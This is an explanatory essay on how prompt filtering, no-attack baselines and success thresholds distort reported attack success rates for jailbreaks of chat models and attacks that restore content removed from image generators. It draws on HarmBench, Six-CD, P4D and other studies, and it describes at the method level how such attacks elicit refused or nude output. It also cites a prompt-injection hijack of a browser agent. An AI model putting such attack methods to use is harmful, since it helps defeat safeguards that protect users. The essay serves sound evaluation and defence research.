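# How prompt filtering, baseline subtraction and success thresholds shape reported attack success rates

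## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals, usually one per prompt, for which an attack on an AI system succeeds. If a tester applies an attack to each of 200 requests that a chatbot ought to refuse and gets 56 harmful answers, the ASR is 28%. Developers cite ASRs as evidence that a safeguard works, and researchers use them to rank models and attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test suite from an industry consortium, traces the measure to earlier research on fooling neural networks with slightly altered inputs.

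Calculating an attack success rate takes one division. The difficulty is in deciding which prompts to keep, whether to count harm that would have happened without an attack, and which outputs count as successes. Changing these choices can turn a good result for a defence into a bad one without rerunning the experiment.

Most of these attacks are jailbreaks. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a plain prompt (a harmful request with no attack applied) often gets a refusal. A jailbreak changes the prompt, or sometimes the system's settings, so that the model complies.

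Some developers go further than refusal and try to remove dangerous material from the model itself. This is called unlearning, and it means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces or retains certain content. For image generators, it is also called concept removal. An attacker tries to make the unlearned model produce that content again.

A content filter is separate from the model and does not change it. It blocks harmful inputs before they reach the model or harmful outputs before they reach the user. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which tests combinations of defences, places an input guard and an output guard at different stages of a six-stage pipeline that includes the model. Filters create a complication that refusal training does not, because the model may write something harmful that no user sees.

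### From a list of prompts to a percentage

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) begins with 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text only, each a short description of something a public model should not do. The team summarised the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote behaviours by hand that would break the law or widely held norms. They removed or altered requests that many people would make for innocent reasons.

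An attack method turns each behaviour into test cases, the inputs that go to the model. HarmBench covers 18 methods, including Direct Request, which uses the plain prompt. The model under test writes its answers by always picking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so the same input gives the same output. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the answer length at 512 tokens. Earlier studies had each chosen their own length, and they found that this setting alone could shift an ASR by up to 30% under the simple text-matching judges then in use.

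A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, then decides whether each output counts as harmful. For most behaviours, HarmBench uses a fine-tuned Llama 2 model that takes the behaviour and the answer and returns 1 if the tested model did the thing or clearly tried to, and 0 otherwise. A malicious script full of bugs still counts, because the aim is to measure the tested model's safeguards separately from its skill. The ASR is the average of these scores.

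Many judges grade outputs instead of giving a yes or no, so someone has to choose a success threshold, the score above which an output counts. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) shows how much the ASR depends on that choice. It tested a jailbreak defence on 33 models with a judge that scored each answer from 0 to 10. Without the defence, the most common score was 10, which about 29.7% of answers received. With the defence, the most common score fell to 2, but 26.9% of answers still scored between 8 and 10 and so count as successes if the threshold is set at 8 or more.

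Attack success rates also differ in their unit of counting. HarmBench's formula averages over test cases, which fits the name's suggestion of a share of attacks, while *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* defines the rate over goals. The two rates are equal with one attempt per goal but can differ with repeated attempts.

### Four rates and the questions they answer

A single ASR is one of four harm rates that a tester can measure. The tester can run the model with or without its defence, and can send it either attacked prompts or plain ones. U stands for the undefended model and D for the defended one, with 0 for plain prompts and 1 for attacked prompts. The counts below are invented.

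| Harmful outputs from 200 prompts | Plain prompts | Attacked prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | U0: 120 (60%) | U1: 160 (80%) |
| Defended model | D0: 50 (25%) | D1: 56 (28%) |

Comparing U1 with D1 shows whether the defence helps. It helps a great deal here, cutting the harm rate under attack from 80% to 28%. Comparing D1 with D0 shows whether the attack adds anything against the defended model. It adds very little, only three percentage points. D1 alone measures how much harm remains, which is 56 harmful outputs from 200 requests.

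All three answers are correct, but they give very different impressions. A reader who mistook the three points for the amount of harm left would think the model nearly safe, while one who took the 28% as the strength of the attack would credit the attack with dozens of harmful outputs that anyone could have obtained just by asking.

Comparing U1 with D1 works only if the defence is the sole difference between the two models. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to refuse by exposing it to attacks during training, a method they named R2D2. The GCG attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against this model and 31.8% of the time against Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. These rates rank the two models, but they are weak evidence about R2D2 because Llama 2 was trained entirely differently. The right comparison is with Zephyr 7B, a closely related model trained without R2D2. Mazeika and colleagues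 made that comparison too and found that R2D2 improved robustness against every attack, though by less when the attack was unlike the one used in training.

U1 also helps check whether the attack works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise anyone testing a defence to remove it and attack the undefended model. If the attack also fails there, it is probably broken, and a low D1 is not evidence that the defence works.

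Sometimes two of the four rates are enough. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* draws on Anthropic's May 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 4.8. The attack was prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text on a web page or in a file to take control of an AI agent that reads it. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, the attack succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards (U1) and 0.5% with them (D1). U0 and D0 aren't needed here because a page with no planted instruction has nothing on it to hijack the agent.

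A chatbot, by contrast, may answer a harmful request without any attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* therefore measures a baseline on the unmodified prompts and interprets each ASR together with it. D0 and U0 are these no-attack baselines. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) goes further and recommends sending the plain prompts to the same model, with the same settings and number of attempts as the attack, and keeping the result for every request. Without per-request results, a tester can't tell whether a rise from 50 harmful outputs to 56 means that the attack unlocked six new requests or that it unlocked 26 and spoiled 20 that had worked as written, perhaps by garbling them. The attack is much more dangerous in the second case.

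### What the number is an estimate of

The four rates describe what happened in one experiment, but people usually draw broader conclusions from such rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper for the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when it makes sense to compare two ASRs. In their example, a team tests a new jailbreak and an existing one on the same system and gets ASRs of 0.65 and 0.40. To conclude that the new jailbreak is better, the team must assume that the difference holds for requests it didn't test and that what it counted is what matters.

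Chouldechova and colleagues use a clinical trial as an analogy. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on standard care. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they use these percentages to estimate survival rates in the wider patient population. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. Suppose instead that the researchers had compared survival after two years on the new treatment with survival after three years on standard care. Everyone alive at three years was also alive at two, so the shorter period favours the new treatment even if it is useless. Recruiting thousands more patients would not help, because the two percentages would still estimate different things. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that studies of attacks on AI systems often make this kind of comparison, though they accept that no reasonable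 medical study would.

In their framework three components fix the estimand of an ASR, and together they make up what the paper calls a probabilistic threat model.

- The success criteria state which outputs really are harmful responses to a given request, as an ideal adjudicator would rule. The judge in the experiment is only a stand-in for that adjudicator.
- The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that the evaluation is about. The prompt set is a sample from it.
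- The attack conditions cover what the attacker knows, what resources the attacker has, and how the attack may proceed.

Once a rule for combining several attempts at one goal is also specified, the estimand is the probability that a goal drawn from that population ends in a real success under those conditions.

For most behaviours in HarmBench, an attack succeeds if the model attempts the behaviour, but for copyright behaviours the model has to reproduce the protected text. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the relatively low ASRs in the copyright category to this stricter standard. An average ASR over both kinds of behaviour mixes two estimands.

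Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. One, conceptual coherence, requires that the estimands themselves be worth comparing. Comparing the two-year and three-year survival rates fails this condition, and so does comparing an attack that gets hundreds of tries at each goal with one that gets a single try. Prompt filtering, which means keeping or dropping test prompts according to how some model responds to them beforehand, can cause the same failure. A tester who keeps only prompts that elicit harm from the undefended model has changed the goal distribution, so the resulting ASR should not be compared with one from the full list.

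Measurement validity requires that each ASR measure its own estimand well. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's breaks this condition, and so does a bad list of prompts. For an earlier study, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. Sent as plain prompts, these produced supposedly harmful answers at rates from 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% on Vicuna 7B, and in some categories the rate reached 80% to 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the political category, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. The models looked unsafe largely because they answered questions that there was little reason to refuse.

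A high no-attack baseline may therefore mean that the model is dangerous or that the prompts are harmless, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

A definition of harm can also be meaningless even if it can be measured precisely. The paper gives the joke example of defining harm as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", which a tester could measure almost perfectly without learning anything about safety.

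The goal distribution seems to me the weakest point in practice.

Mazeika and colleagues wrote their behaviours by hand rather than sampling them at random from the requests that malicious users send. An ASR on such a list measures success on that list exactly, but it is only a loose guide to success on other requests. This matters less when comparing two defences on the same prompts, since anything odd about the list affects both. Chouldechova and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework has limited reach. A tester who only wants to show that a model can be made to do something terrible needs one example, not a success rate.

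### The older rule for image classifiers

Researchers on image classifiers faced the baseline problem years before chatbots and settled on a different denominator, the images that the model labels correctly before the attack. Their attacks make small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. A classifier also mislabels some unaltered pictures, and it would be odd to count those mistakes as successful attacks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, called success rates "less meaningful" where the model gets the original image wrong. They tested their attacks on 1,000 images that all the models they studied classified correctly.

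*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) defines the ASR for an attack that aims at any wrong label as the number of images the model gets right before the attack and wrong after it, divided by the number it gets right before. The paper calculates accuracy under attack as a share of all images.

The two figures fit together simply. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, apply the attack only to images that the model first got right, which gives

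accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR).

If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. An attack with an ASR of 50% makes the model misclassify 450 of those 900, which lowers its accuracy to 45%. The model is now wrong on 55% of the images although the ASR is 50%, because it already misclassified 100 images without the attack.

The ASR alone can therefore make a poor classifier look good. In the 2019 benchmark, an undefended ImageNet model had a clean accuracy of 78.0%, and a defended one called ALP had 49.0%. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack had an ASR of 50% on the first and 20% on the second. The defence would seem to have cut the attacker's success by more than half. But accuracy under attack would be 39.0% for the first and 39.2% for the second, so the defence would barely help a user facing this attack, and it would lower accuracy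 by 29 percentage points when there was no attack. Carlini and colleagues say that every evaluation of a defence should report clean accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that papers often require the original input to be classified correctly, but that this requirement varies. Even the 2019 benchmark drops it for attacks that aim at one particular wrong label, and divides by the total number of images.

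Jailbreak research commonly uses a different denominator. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives both definitions. In classification, the ASR covers only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. In jailbreaking, it is one minus the refusal rate over all harmful requests. Under the second definition, a request counts as a success even if the model would have answered it without the attack. In the invented table above, this could be true of as many as 50 of the 56 successes.

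## Keeping only prompts that elicit harm from the undefended model

Many prompts on a list of harmful requests produce nothing harmful, even from a model with no defence. Some researchers therefore send every plain prompt to the undefended model first and keep only the ones that elicit harm. This makes the test smaller and leaves only prompts for which the defence has a harmful response to prevent. It also changes the reported attack success rate, sometimes by a lot.

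If h is the share of prompts that the tester keeps, then

full-set rate = h × (rate on kept prompts) + (1 − h) × (rate on dropped prompts).

This is a weighted average, so it holds for all four rates, U0 to D1. Suppose 20% of the prompts elicit harm from the undefended model, a defence stops half of that harm, and the other 80% are safe with or without the defence. With the defence, the harm rate on the full set is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0%, or 10%. A paper that filters first reports 50% for the same defence.

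The defence halves the harm with or without filtering, from 20% to 10% on the full set and from 100% to 50% on the kept prompts. Filtering therefore distorts a paper's results much less if the paper reports the share of harm removed than if it reports only the harm left over. The relative reduction is exactly the same only if the dropped prompts contribute no harm, which is rarely true of real prompt sets.

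### One prompt set, cut several ways

Image generators show the difficulty well because their output is random. Stable Diffusion, the openly available generator used in most of the studies below, starts each picture from random noise, so the same prompt can produce a nude figure on one run and a clothed one on the next. Each prompt therefore has its own harm rate, and the tester has to decide how high that rate must be to keep the prompt.

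Prompts usually come from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that Patrick Schramowski and colleagues released in 2023. It covers hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, nudity, shocking images and illegal activity. Researchers often use only part of it. For example, *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) evaluated nudity separately from the other categories.

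Three papers from 2026 select the nudity subset differently. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, kept the 88 prompts with a nudity score above 50% and fewer than 77 tokens. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Exploitable*, took the 200 prompts with the highest nudity. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, used 142 prompts, which they describe only as the ones related to nudity. All three report results for plain prompts with no attack. UCE and ESD, in the last two rows below, are unlearning methods.

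| | Kim and colleagues | Komaei Koma and colleagues | Novello and Tonello |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P prompts kept | 88 | 200 | 142 |
| Stable Diffusion version | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Nudity detector and threshold | NudeNet, 0.75 | OpenNSFW2, 0.5 | NudeNet, 0.6 |
| Undefended model (U0) | 35.2% | 50% | 66.9% |
| After UCE (D0) | 2.3% | 6% | 39.4% |
| After ESD (D0) | 3.2% | 46% | not tested |

ESD removes 91% of nudity in one paper and 8% in another. For UCE, the three papers report 94%, 88% and 41%.

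The choice of prompts can't explain all of the difference, because the detectors and thresholds differ as well. Kim and colleagues count only 95 prompts in I2P that score above 50%, so their 88 should be more reliably explicit than a top 200, yet they give the lower undefended rate. The detector probably has a large effect here. Whatever the cause, a table that listed these figures together as "nudity on I2P" would be comparing three different estimands.

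The prompts can even differ between columns of the same table. Kim and colleagues report results for the 88 plain prompts next to results for two attacks, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023, *To Generate or Not?*). They state that they used 95 prompts for each attack, but their percentages are multiples of 1/92 for Ring-A-Bell and 1/81 for UnlearnDiffAtk, so some prompts seem to be missing. Subtracting one column from another would then mix the effect of the attack with the effect of using different prompts.

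### Six-CD and its filtered lists

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) make the fullest argument for filtering in *Six-CD*, a benchmark of unlearning methods for image generators. Its prompts for nudity and for harm (such as violence, suicide and hate) come from I2P and three other collections. Ren and colleagues generate N images per prompt from different random starting points and define the prompt's effectiveness as n/N, where n is the number of images a detector flags. Most I2P prompts score low, especially the nudity ones.

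Six-CD offers 6,326 harm prompts and 4,518 nudity prompts. Its filtered lists keep only the prompts with an effectiveness of 4/5 or 5/5, which leaves 991 for harm and 1,539 for nudity. So h, the share of prompts kept, is about 16% for harm and 34% for nudity.

Ren and colleagues give two reasons for the shorter lists. First, they reduce wasted evaluation. When a prompt has an effectiveness of 1/5, about 80% of the undefended model's images are harmless, and Ren and colleagues consider it meaningless to evaluate unlearning on those. Second, they make comparisons between categories fairer. A prompt that names a celebrity nearly always produces the celebrity, while a prompt meant to produce nudity often doesn't, so a developer who compared raw detection rates might put too little effort into removing nudity.

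The fairness argument is weaker than it looks. Dividing by the undefended model's result already corrects for prompts that rarely work, and nobody has to drop any prompts to do it. Ren and colleagues define exactly such a measure:

share removed = 1 − (harmful images after unlearning ÷ harmful images before unlearning).

They calculated this for nine unlearning methods on both the full and filtered lists. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.977 for harm and 0.984 for nudity, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. They concluded that the filtered lists are a reasonable substitute for the full ones.

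The table behind those correlations is mislabeled. Its caption describes the values as the percentage of unwanted content removed. The entry for a method called SPM on the filtered harm prompts is 99.9%, which would make SPM almost perfect. But the detection rates in the paper's appendix are 76.83% for the undefended model and 76.89% after SPM. SPM removed nothing, so 99.9% must be the percentage remaining.

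Other entries fit the same reading. A method called SEGA cut the detection rate from 76.83% to 16.89%, which leaves 22% of the harm, and the table prints 22.9%. A reader who trusts the caption will therefore rank the methods in reverse, with SPM first and SEGA last. The entry for a method called SLD on the filtered nudity prompts fits neither reading, because the table prints 16.3% while the appendix implies that about 51% of the harm remained. The mislabelling itself doesn't affect the correlations, because replacing every figure x with 100 − x in both lists leaves a correlation unchanged.

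### What the filter takes for granted

The simplest argument for filtering is that if the undefended model never does anything harmful with a prompt, there is no harm for the defence to prevent. This is true, but defences can also cause harm, which a filtered test can hardly detect. When the undefended model's attack success rate on the kept prompts is 100%, the defended model's rate can only be the same or lower.

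Defences sometimes backfire. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven jailbreak defences on six open language models and counted how often each model failed to refuse unsafe requests from the XSTest set. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 7.5% of the requests without a defence and 31.5% with Self-Paraphrase, a defence that rewords the request. Self-Paraphrase did worse than no defence on five of the six models.

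A filter would have kept only the 7.5% of requests that the undefended Llama accepted. Even if the defended model accepted all of them, they would account for only 7.5 of the 31.5 percentage points. The other 24 points must come from the 92.5% of requests that the filter would have dropped, so at least 26% of those went from refused to accepted. A filtered test would have missed all of these newly accepted requests and might well have made the defence look like an improvement.

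Accepting a reworded request is not always harmful, because the rewording may have removed the harm. Zhang and colleagues think rewording often leaves the harmful intent in place.

A prompt can also look inert by luck. If a prompt produces a harmful image 20% of the time, the chance of getting no harmful images in five tries is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Filtering also assumes that the dropped prompts would stay safe under attack, which is much less plausible. The filter is based on plain prompts, but an attack is meant to make prompts elicit harm that they wouldn't elicit as written. In tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues, the undefended model produced nudity from only half of the 200 plain prompts, so filtering would have dropped about 100. Their BEAP attack succeeded on 95% to 99% of all 200 prompts against five unlearned models. Even if every kept prompt succeeded, a 95% success rate means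 that at least 90% of the dropped prompts did too.

BEAP could generate up to 100 images per prompt, so some of that success may come from extra tries rather than better prompts. The assumption is still wrong, because the dropped prompts were not safe in either case.

The assumption is even worse for chat models. Filtering XSTest on the undefended Llama would remove the 92.5% of requests that the model refuses, which are the ones jailbreaks are meant to make it answer.

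### Whether rankings survive

Filtering might not matter to a tester who only wants to know which defence is best, as long as it doesn't change the ranking. The correlations reported by Ren and colleagues are the main evidence that it doesn't. On the harm prompts, the nine methods rank in the same order on the filtered and full lists, except that two tie on the full list.

I would put less weight on those correlations than their size suggests. The methods leave between 24% and 99% of the harm, and with a spread that wide, a correlation stays high even when individual results change a lot. Negative prompting, which tells the generator what to avoid, leaves 40.9% of the harm on the full list and 56.7% on the filtered one, while UCE leaves 77.6% and 67.8%. The filtered prompts are also part of the full list, so the two sets of results were bound to be similar. And the comparison used only plain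 prompts, so it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold under attack.

Kim and colleagues tested their 88 prompts with five images for each, and also ran the NudeNet detector on images from all 4,703 prompts in I2P. The right-hand column below counts detections of the four body-part labels used in both tests.

| | Explicit images, 88 kept prompts | Detections, all 4,703 prompts |
|---|---|---|
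| Undefended model | 35.23% | 149 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.64% | 23 |
| AGE | 0.23% | 22 |
| MACE | 0.00% | 48 |

On the 88 prompts, MACE produces no explicit images, while AdvUnlearn has a rate of 23.64%. On the full set, MACE leaves about twice as many detections as AdvUnlearn. The 23.64% figure is somewhat suspect, because the same table gives AdvUnlearn a rate of only 1.23% under UnlearnDiffAtk, and an attack shouldn't make a model that much safer. But MACE also falls behind AGE. The two are nearly level on the 88 prompts, with zero and one explicit image out of 440, yet MACE has about twice as many detections on the full set.

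In the identity, MACE's rate is zero on the kept prompts and above zero on the dropped ones. Nearly all of its remaining failures seem to be on prompts that the filtered test excludes.

Much of the undefended model's harm probably also comes from the 4,615 prompts outside the 88-prompt subset. If Kim and colleagues generated one image per prompt for the full set, the 88 prompts would have produced about 31 explicit images. Most of the 149 detections would then have come from the other prompts, unless those 31 images averaged more than two detections each.

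### Ordinary use and other models

Whether that matters depends on whom the test is meant to protect. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) sorts test prompts for nudity into harsh, nuanced and safe. Harsh prompts, such as Six-CD's, name the unwanted content explicitly and repeatedly, while I2P's prompts are classed as nuanced. The paper is partly concerned with people who customise an image generator for innocent reasons and then get nude images they never asked for. A test meant to protect them needs to measure occasional failures on mild prompts.

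Mild prompts can also produce more harmful images in total than explicit ones. For example, if 950 mild prompts each produce a harmful image 5% of the time and 50 explicit prompts do so 90% of the time, generating one image per prompt gives about 48 harmful images from the mild prompts and 45 from the explicit ones. A filter at 4/5 keeps nearly all of the explicit prompts and practically none of the mild ones, so it discards the prompts responsible for more than half of the harmful images. This may be acceptable if the aim is to stop someone who is determined to get explicit images, but not if the aim is to estimate how often ordinary users run into them.

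Prompts that elicit harm from one undefended model may not elicit it from another. Ren and colleagues chose their prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which produced nudity from them 81.0% of the time in the main results. In a further test, Stable Diffusion 3, a later model, did so only 17.4% of the time. After ESD, the rates were similar, at 12.0% for the older model and 13.8% for the newer one. ESD had therefore reduced nudity by 85% in the older model but by only about 21% in the newer one. A tester who borrows a filtered list needs to measure U0 again on the new model.

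### Regression to the mean

Filtering on a handful of images causes another problem, even if all of the assumptions above hold. Some prompts pass the filter because they reliably produce harmful images, and others pass because they happened to produce them that time. Prompts in the second group tend to produce fewer harmful images when they are run again, an effect called regression to the mean.

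Suppose that every prompt in a set has a true harm rate of exactly 60%. The tester generates five images per prompt and keeps the prompts that score at least 4 out of 5. The chance of exactly four harmful images is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or 25.9%, and the chance of five is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. So the filter keeps about 34% of the prompts, and their average score is

(0.8 × 25.9% + 1.0 × 7.8%) ÷ 33.7% ≈ 85%.

These prompts are no different from the ones the tester dropped. On fresh images, their rate falls back to 60%. If the tester adds a useless defence, measures 60%, and compares that with the 85% from the selection round, the defence seems to have removed 29% of the harm.

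The size of the error depends on how much the prompts' true rates differ. If half of the prompts had a true rate of 95% and the other half 5%, the kept prompts would average about 96% at selection and 95% afterwards, and a useless defence would seem to remove only about 1%. The error comes from prompts with true rates in the middle, which pass or fail the filter largely by chance.

Six-CD's results look like a mild case of regression to the mean. Every prompt on the filtered harm list scored at least 80% at selection, but the undefended model's rate in the appendix is 76.83%. This explanation depends on the appendix results coming from the filtered list, and the paper is inconsistent about that. One sentence mentions all the prompts, while a figure caption and the description of the experiments point to the filtered lists, but the filtered list fits the numbers better. The appendix gives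 the undefended model's new rate alongside each method's rate, so the two can be compared directly. If SPM had been measured against the 80% minimum from selection instead, it would have seemed to remove at least 4% of the harm, when it removed none.

The drop is bigger for Kim and colleagues' 88 prompts, which all had nudity scores above 50% but produced explicit images from the undefended model only 35.23% of the time. Regression to the mean may explain part of this. A stricter detector setting could also explain it, and the published figures don't separate the two.

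The remedy is to select prompts using one set of images and measure attack success on another. After choosing the prompts, the tester sets the first images aside and runs both the undefended and the defended model on the kept prompts with new random seeds. This requires one extra run of the undefended model on those prompts.

Reusing the old starting points is not enough to prevent bias. It would work for a defence that left the model completely unchanged, because the model would reproduce the same images. But a defence that alters the images without making them any safer has much the same effect as drawing new starting points. Some borderline prompts that used to give harmful images now give safe ones. Others have gone from safe images to harmful ones, but the filter has already removed those prompts, so the tester counts only the improvements.

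The same thing can happen with a language model set up as in HarmBench, which gives the same answer to a prompt every time, so resampling is no help. One option is to measure both models on reworded versions of the kept prompts. Another is to compare the defence with a sham, such as a change to the system prompt unrelated to safety. If the sham also lowers the harm rate, that much of the defence's apparent success is an artefact.

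Developers run into this problem when they build a test from prompts that an earlier model got wrong. Suppose an old and a new model each respond harmfully to certain borderline prompts 30% of the time. If the developer collects the prompts on which the old model failed in one trial, the old model's recorded failure rate on that set is 100% by construction. The new model will fail on about 30% of them, although it is no safer. Such a set is good for checking whether known failures persist, but it can't show how much safer the new model is unless the developer also reruns the old one.Nor does the failure rate on the set estimate the rate in ordinary use.

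A tester can get most of the savings from filtering while discarding less information. With Six-CD's harm prompts, for instance, the tester could use all 991 kept prompts and a random 500 of the 5,335 dropped ones, which together make up less than a quarter of the full list. The tester could then use the identity, with h at 16%, to estimate the full-set rate. The 500 dropped prompts could also reveal a defence that backfires or an attack that works where the plain prompt did not.

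## Keeping only prompts that are safe without an attack

A tester can also filter prompts with the defended model. The tester sends it every prompt without an attack, keeps those it refuses or answers harmlessly, and attacks only those. Since the model handled these prompts safely before, any later harm should come from the attack. Tests of image classifiers use the same rule, but with a correct label in place of a harmless answer.

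In the invented example with 200 prompts, the filter drops the 50 that elicited harm from the defended model without an attack and keeps 150. If the attack made six of those 150 elicit harm, the ASR is 6/150, or 4%. If it made 26 of them elicit harm but stopped 20 of the dropped prompts from doing so, the ASR is 26/150, or about 17%. D1 is 28% in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference.

The drawback is that each defence gets its own denominator. A strong defence blocks many plain prompts, including difficult ones, and the attack then gets a chance at all of them. A weak defence blocks only the easy prompts, and its failures on the rest drop out of the test. To compare the two, a reader has to put those failures back:

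share still safe = (1 − D0) × (1 − ASR on kept prompts).

This has the same form as the formula for a classifier's accuracy under attack. It assumes that an attacker can always use the plain prompt where that already works. In the example with 26 unlocked prompts, 75% × 83% gives about 62%, so 124 of the 200 requests stay safe both with and without the attack.

### P4D's ideal prompts

*Prompting4Debugging* combines this filter with the one based on the undefended model. Chin and colleagues generated three images for each of 854 nudity prompts from I2P and counted a prompt as unsafe if a detector found nudity in any of the three. They kept the prompts that were unsafe on standard Stable Diffusion but safe on the defended model, which they call ideal prompts.

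Three of the paper's defended models run on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One uses ESD, which retrains part of the generator. The other two, SLD-MAX and SLD-STRONG, are settings of SLD, which steers the generator away from unwanted content while it makes the picture. The attack, P4D, comes in two versions, and in the combined failure rate below, a prompt counts as broken if either version works. The last two rows are recalculated from the published figures and do not appear in the paper.

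| | ESD | SLD-MAX | SLD-STRONG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal prompts, out of 854 | 361 | 204 | 112 |
| Failure rate under the combined attack | 66.58% | 52.66% | 55.29% |
| Ideal prompts broken | about 240 | about 107 | about 62 |
| Ideal prompts still safe | about 121 | about 97 | about 50 |

ESD has the highest failure rate of the three models, but it also has the most prompts that stay safe under attack. The attack succeeds on more prompts with ESD than with either SLD model because ESD starts with many more safe prompts.

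The counts are comparable because all three defences were tested on the same pool, the prompts that elicit nudity from the undefended model. A smaller ideal set means the defence failed on more of that pool without any attack. The paper doesn't give the pool's size, but it must be between 361 and 854. At the lower limit, the share of the pool that yields nudity with or without the attack is about 67% for ESD, 73% for SLD-MAX and 86% for SLD-STRONG. The order is the same at the upper limit, where the shares are 86%, 89% and 94%.

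Chin and colleagues acknowledge that ESD gave the best protection before the attack. They suggest that its retraining may only have cut the link between certain words and unsafe images, which would leave it exposed to an attacker's optimised prompts. That may be true, but the 66.58% doesn't show that ESD ends up less safe than SLD.

Two of their other experiments support the recalculated ranking. In one, they ran a version of the attack at three prompt lengths, counted it as successful if it worked at any length, and used a stronger form of it against SLD. The failure rates rose to 77.91% for ESD, 66.34% for SLD-MAX and 77.98% for SLD-STRONG, which leaves about 80, 69 and 25 prompts safe, respectively. ESD still comes first, though its lead over SLD-MAX shrank from 24 prompts to 11.

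In the other experiment, they pooled the successful attack prompts from all the defended models and ran the whole collection on each one, so every defence had the same denominator. For one version of the attack, the collection had 405 prompts, and ESD produced nudity from 61% of them, SLD-MAX from 89% and SLD-STRONG from 90%. ESD had the most broken prompts to begin with, so it probably contributed the most to the collection. That should have counted against it, but it still did better than both SLD models.

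Chin and colleagues also tested a fourth defended model, SD-NEGP, which uses negative prompting. It runs on Stable Diffusion 2.0, so it doesn't belong in this ranking.

### What random words can do

Every ideal prompt has a recorded harm rate of zero on the defended model. Chin and colleagues included controls that test whether all later harm is due to the attack. In one, they inserted random words into the ideal prompts. P4D-K, one of the two versions of the attack, also inserts words but optimises them.

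| Failure rate on ideal nudity prompts | ESD | SLD-MAX | SLD-STRONG | SD-NEGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words inserted | 14.13% | 22.94% | 23.12% | 18.24% |
| P4D-K | 47.19% | 38.69% | 37.84% | 20.36% |

Random words break between 14% and 23% of prompts that had just passed as safe. This is partly because three images are a very small sample. A prompt that makes the defended model produce nudity in 20% of images has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of passing the filter with three clean images. On three fresh images, it has a 49% chance of producing at least one nude. Here, regression to the mean makes the defence look worse.

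Chin and colleagues took their random seeds from the dataset, so the images in the random-word control were new only because the wording changed. The extra words may also have diluted the part of the prompt that the defence reacts to, which would be a real weakness. Rerunning the unaltered ideal prompts with new seeds would help separate this effect from that of generating a new image. Detector mistakes explain only a little of the control's success. When people checked the control's flagged images, between 11% and 19% were false alarms.

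An ASR on initially safe prompts needs a control, such as random or shuffled words. On SD-NEGP, P4D-K's ASR is about two percentage points higher than that of random words, a difference of four or five prompts out of 209. On SLD-MAX, shuffling the words of the prompt succeeded on 27.74% of ideal prompts, while the other version of P4D succeeded on 25.67%. On ESD, however, P4D-K succeeded on more than three times as many prompts as random words did.

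P4D's successes are not mostly luck, though. Chin and colleagues reran each successful attack prompt with ten new seeds. On average, seven to ten of those seeds gave an unsafe image, depending on the defended model. A prompt that had succeeded only because of a lucky seed would usually have done much worse.

### Questions that chat models refuse

Researchers have another reason to want prompts that chat models refuse. An attack counts as a jailbreak only if the model would have refused the original request. Many of the 160 questions discussed earlier, from *Forbidden Question Dataset* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), fail this test because they are innocuous and models answer them as written.

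Chouldechova and colleagues treat this as a failure of content validity, which means that the items in a test don't represent the subject the test is supposed to cover. They fault many of the political questions for asking whether the model can do something, such as write campaign materials, without naming a candidate or campaign. Llama 3 answered one of these by offering to help and asking for details, which doesn't really breach the policy. Yet Chu and colleagues reported jailbreak success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as a sign that the policy was failing. Llama 3 refused the only question that Chouldechova and colleagues judged a clear violation, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

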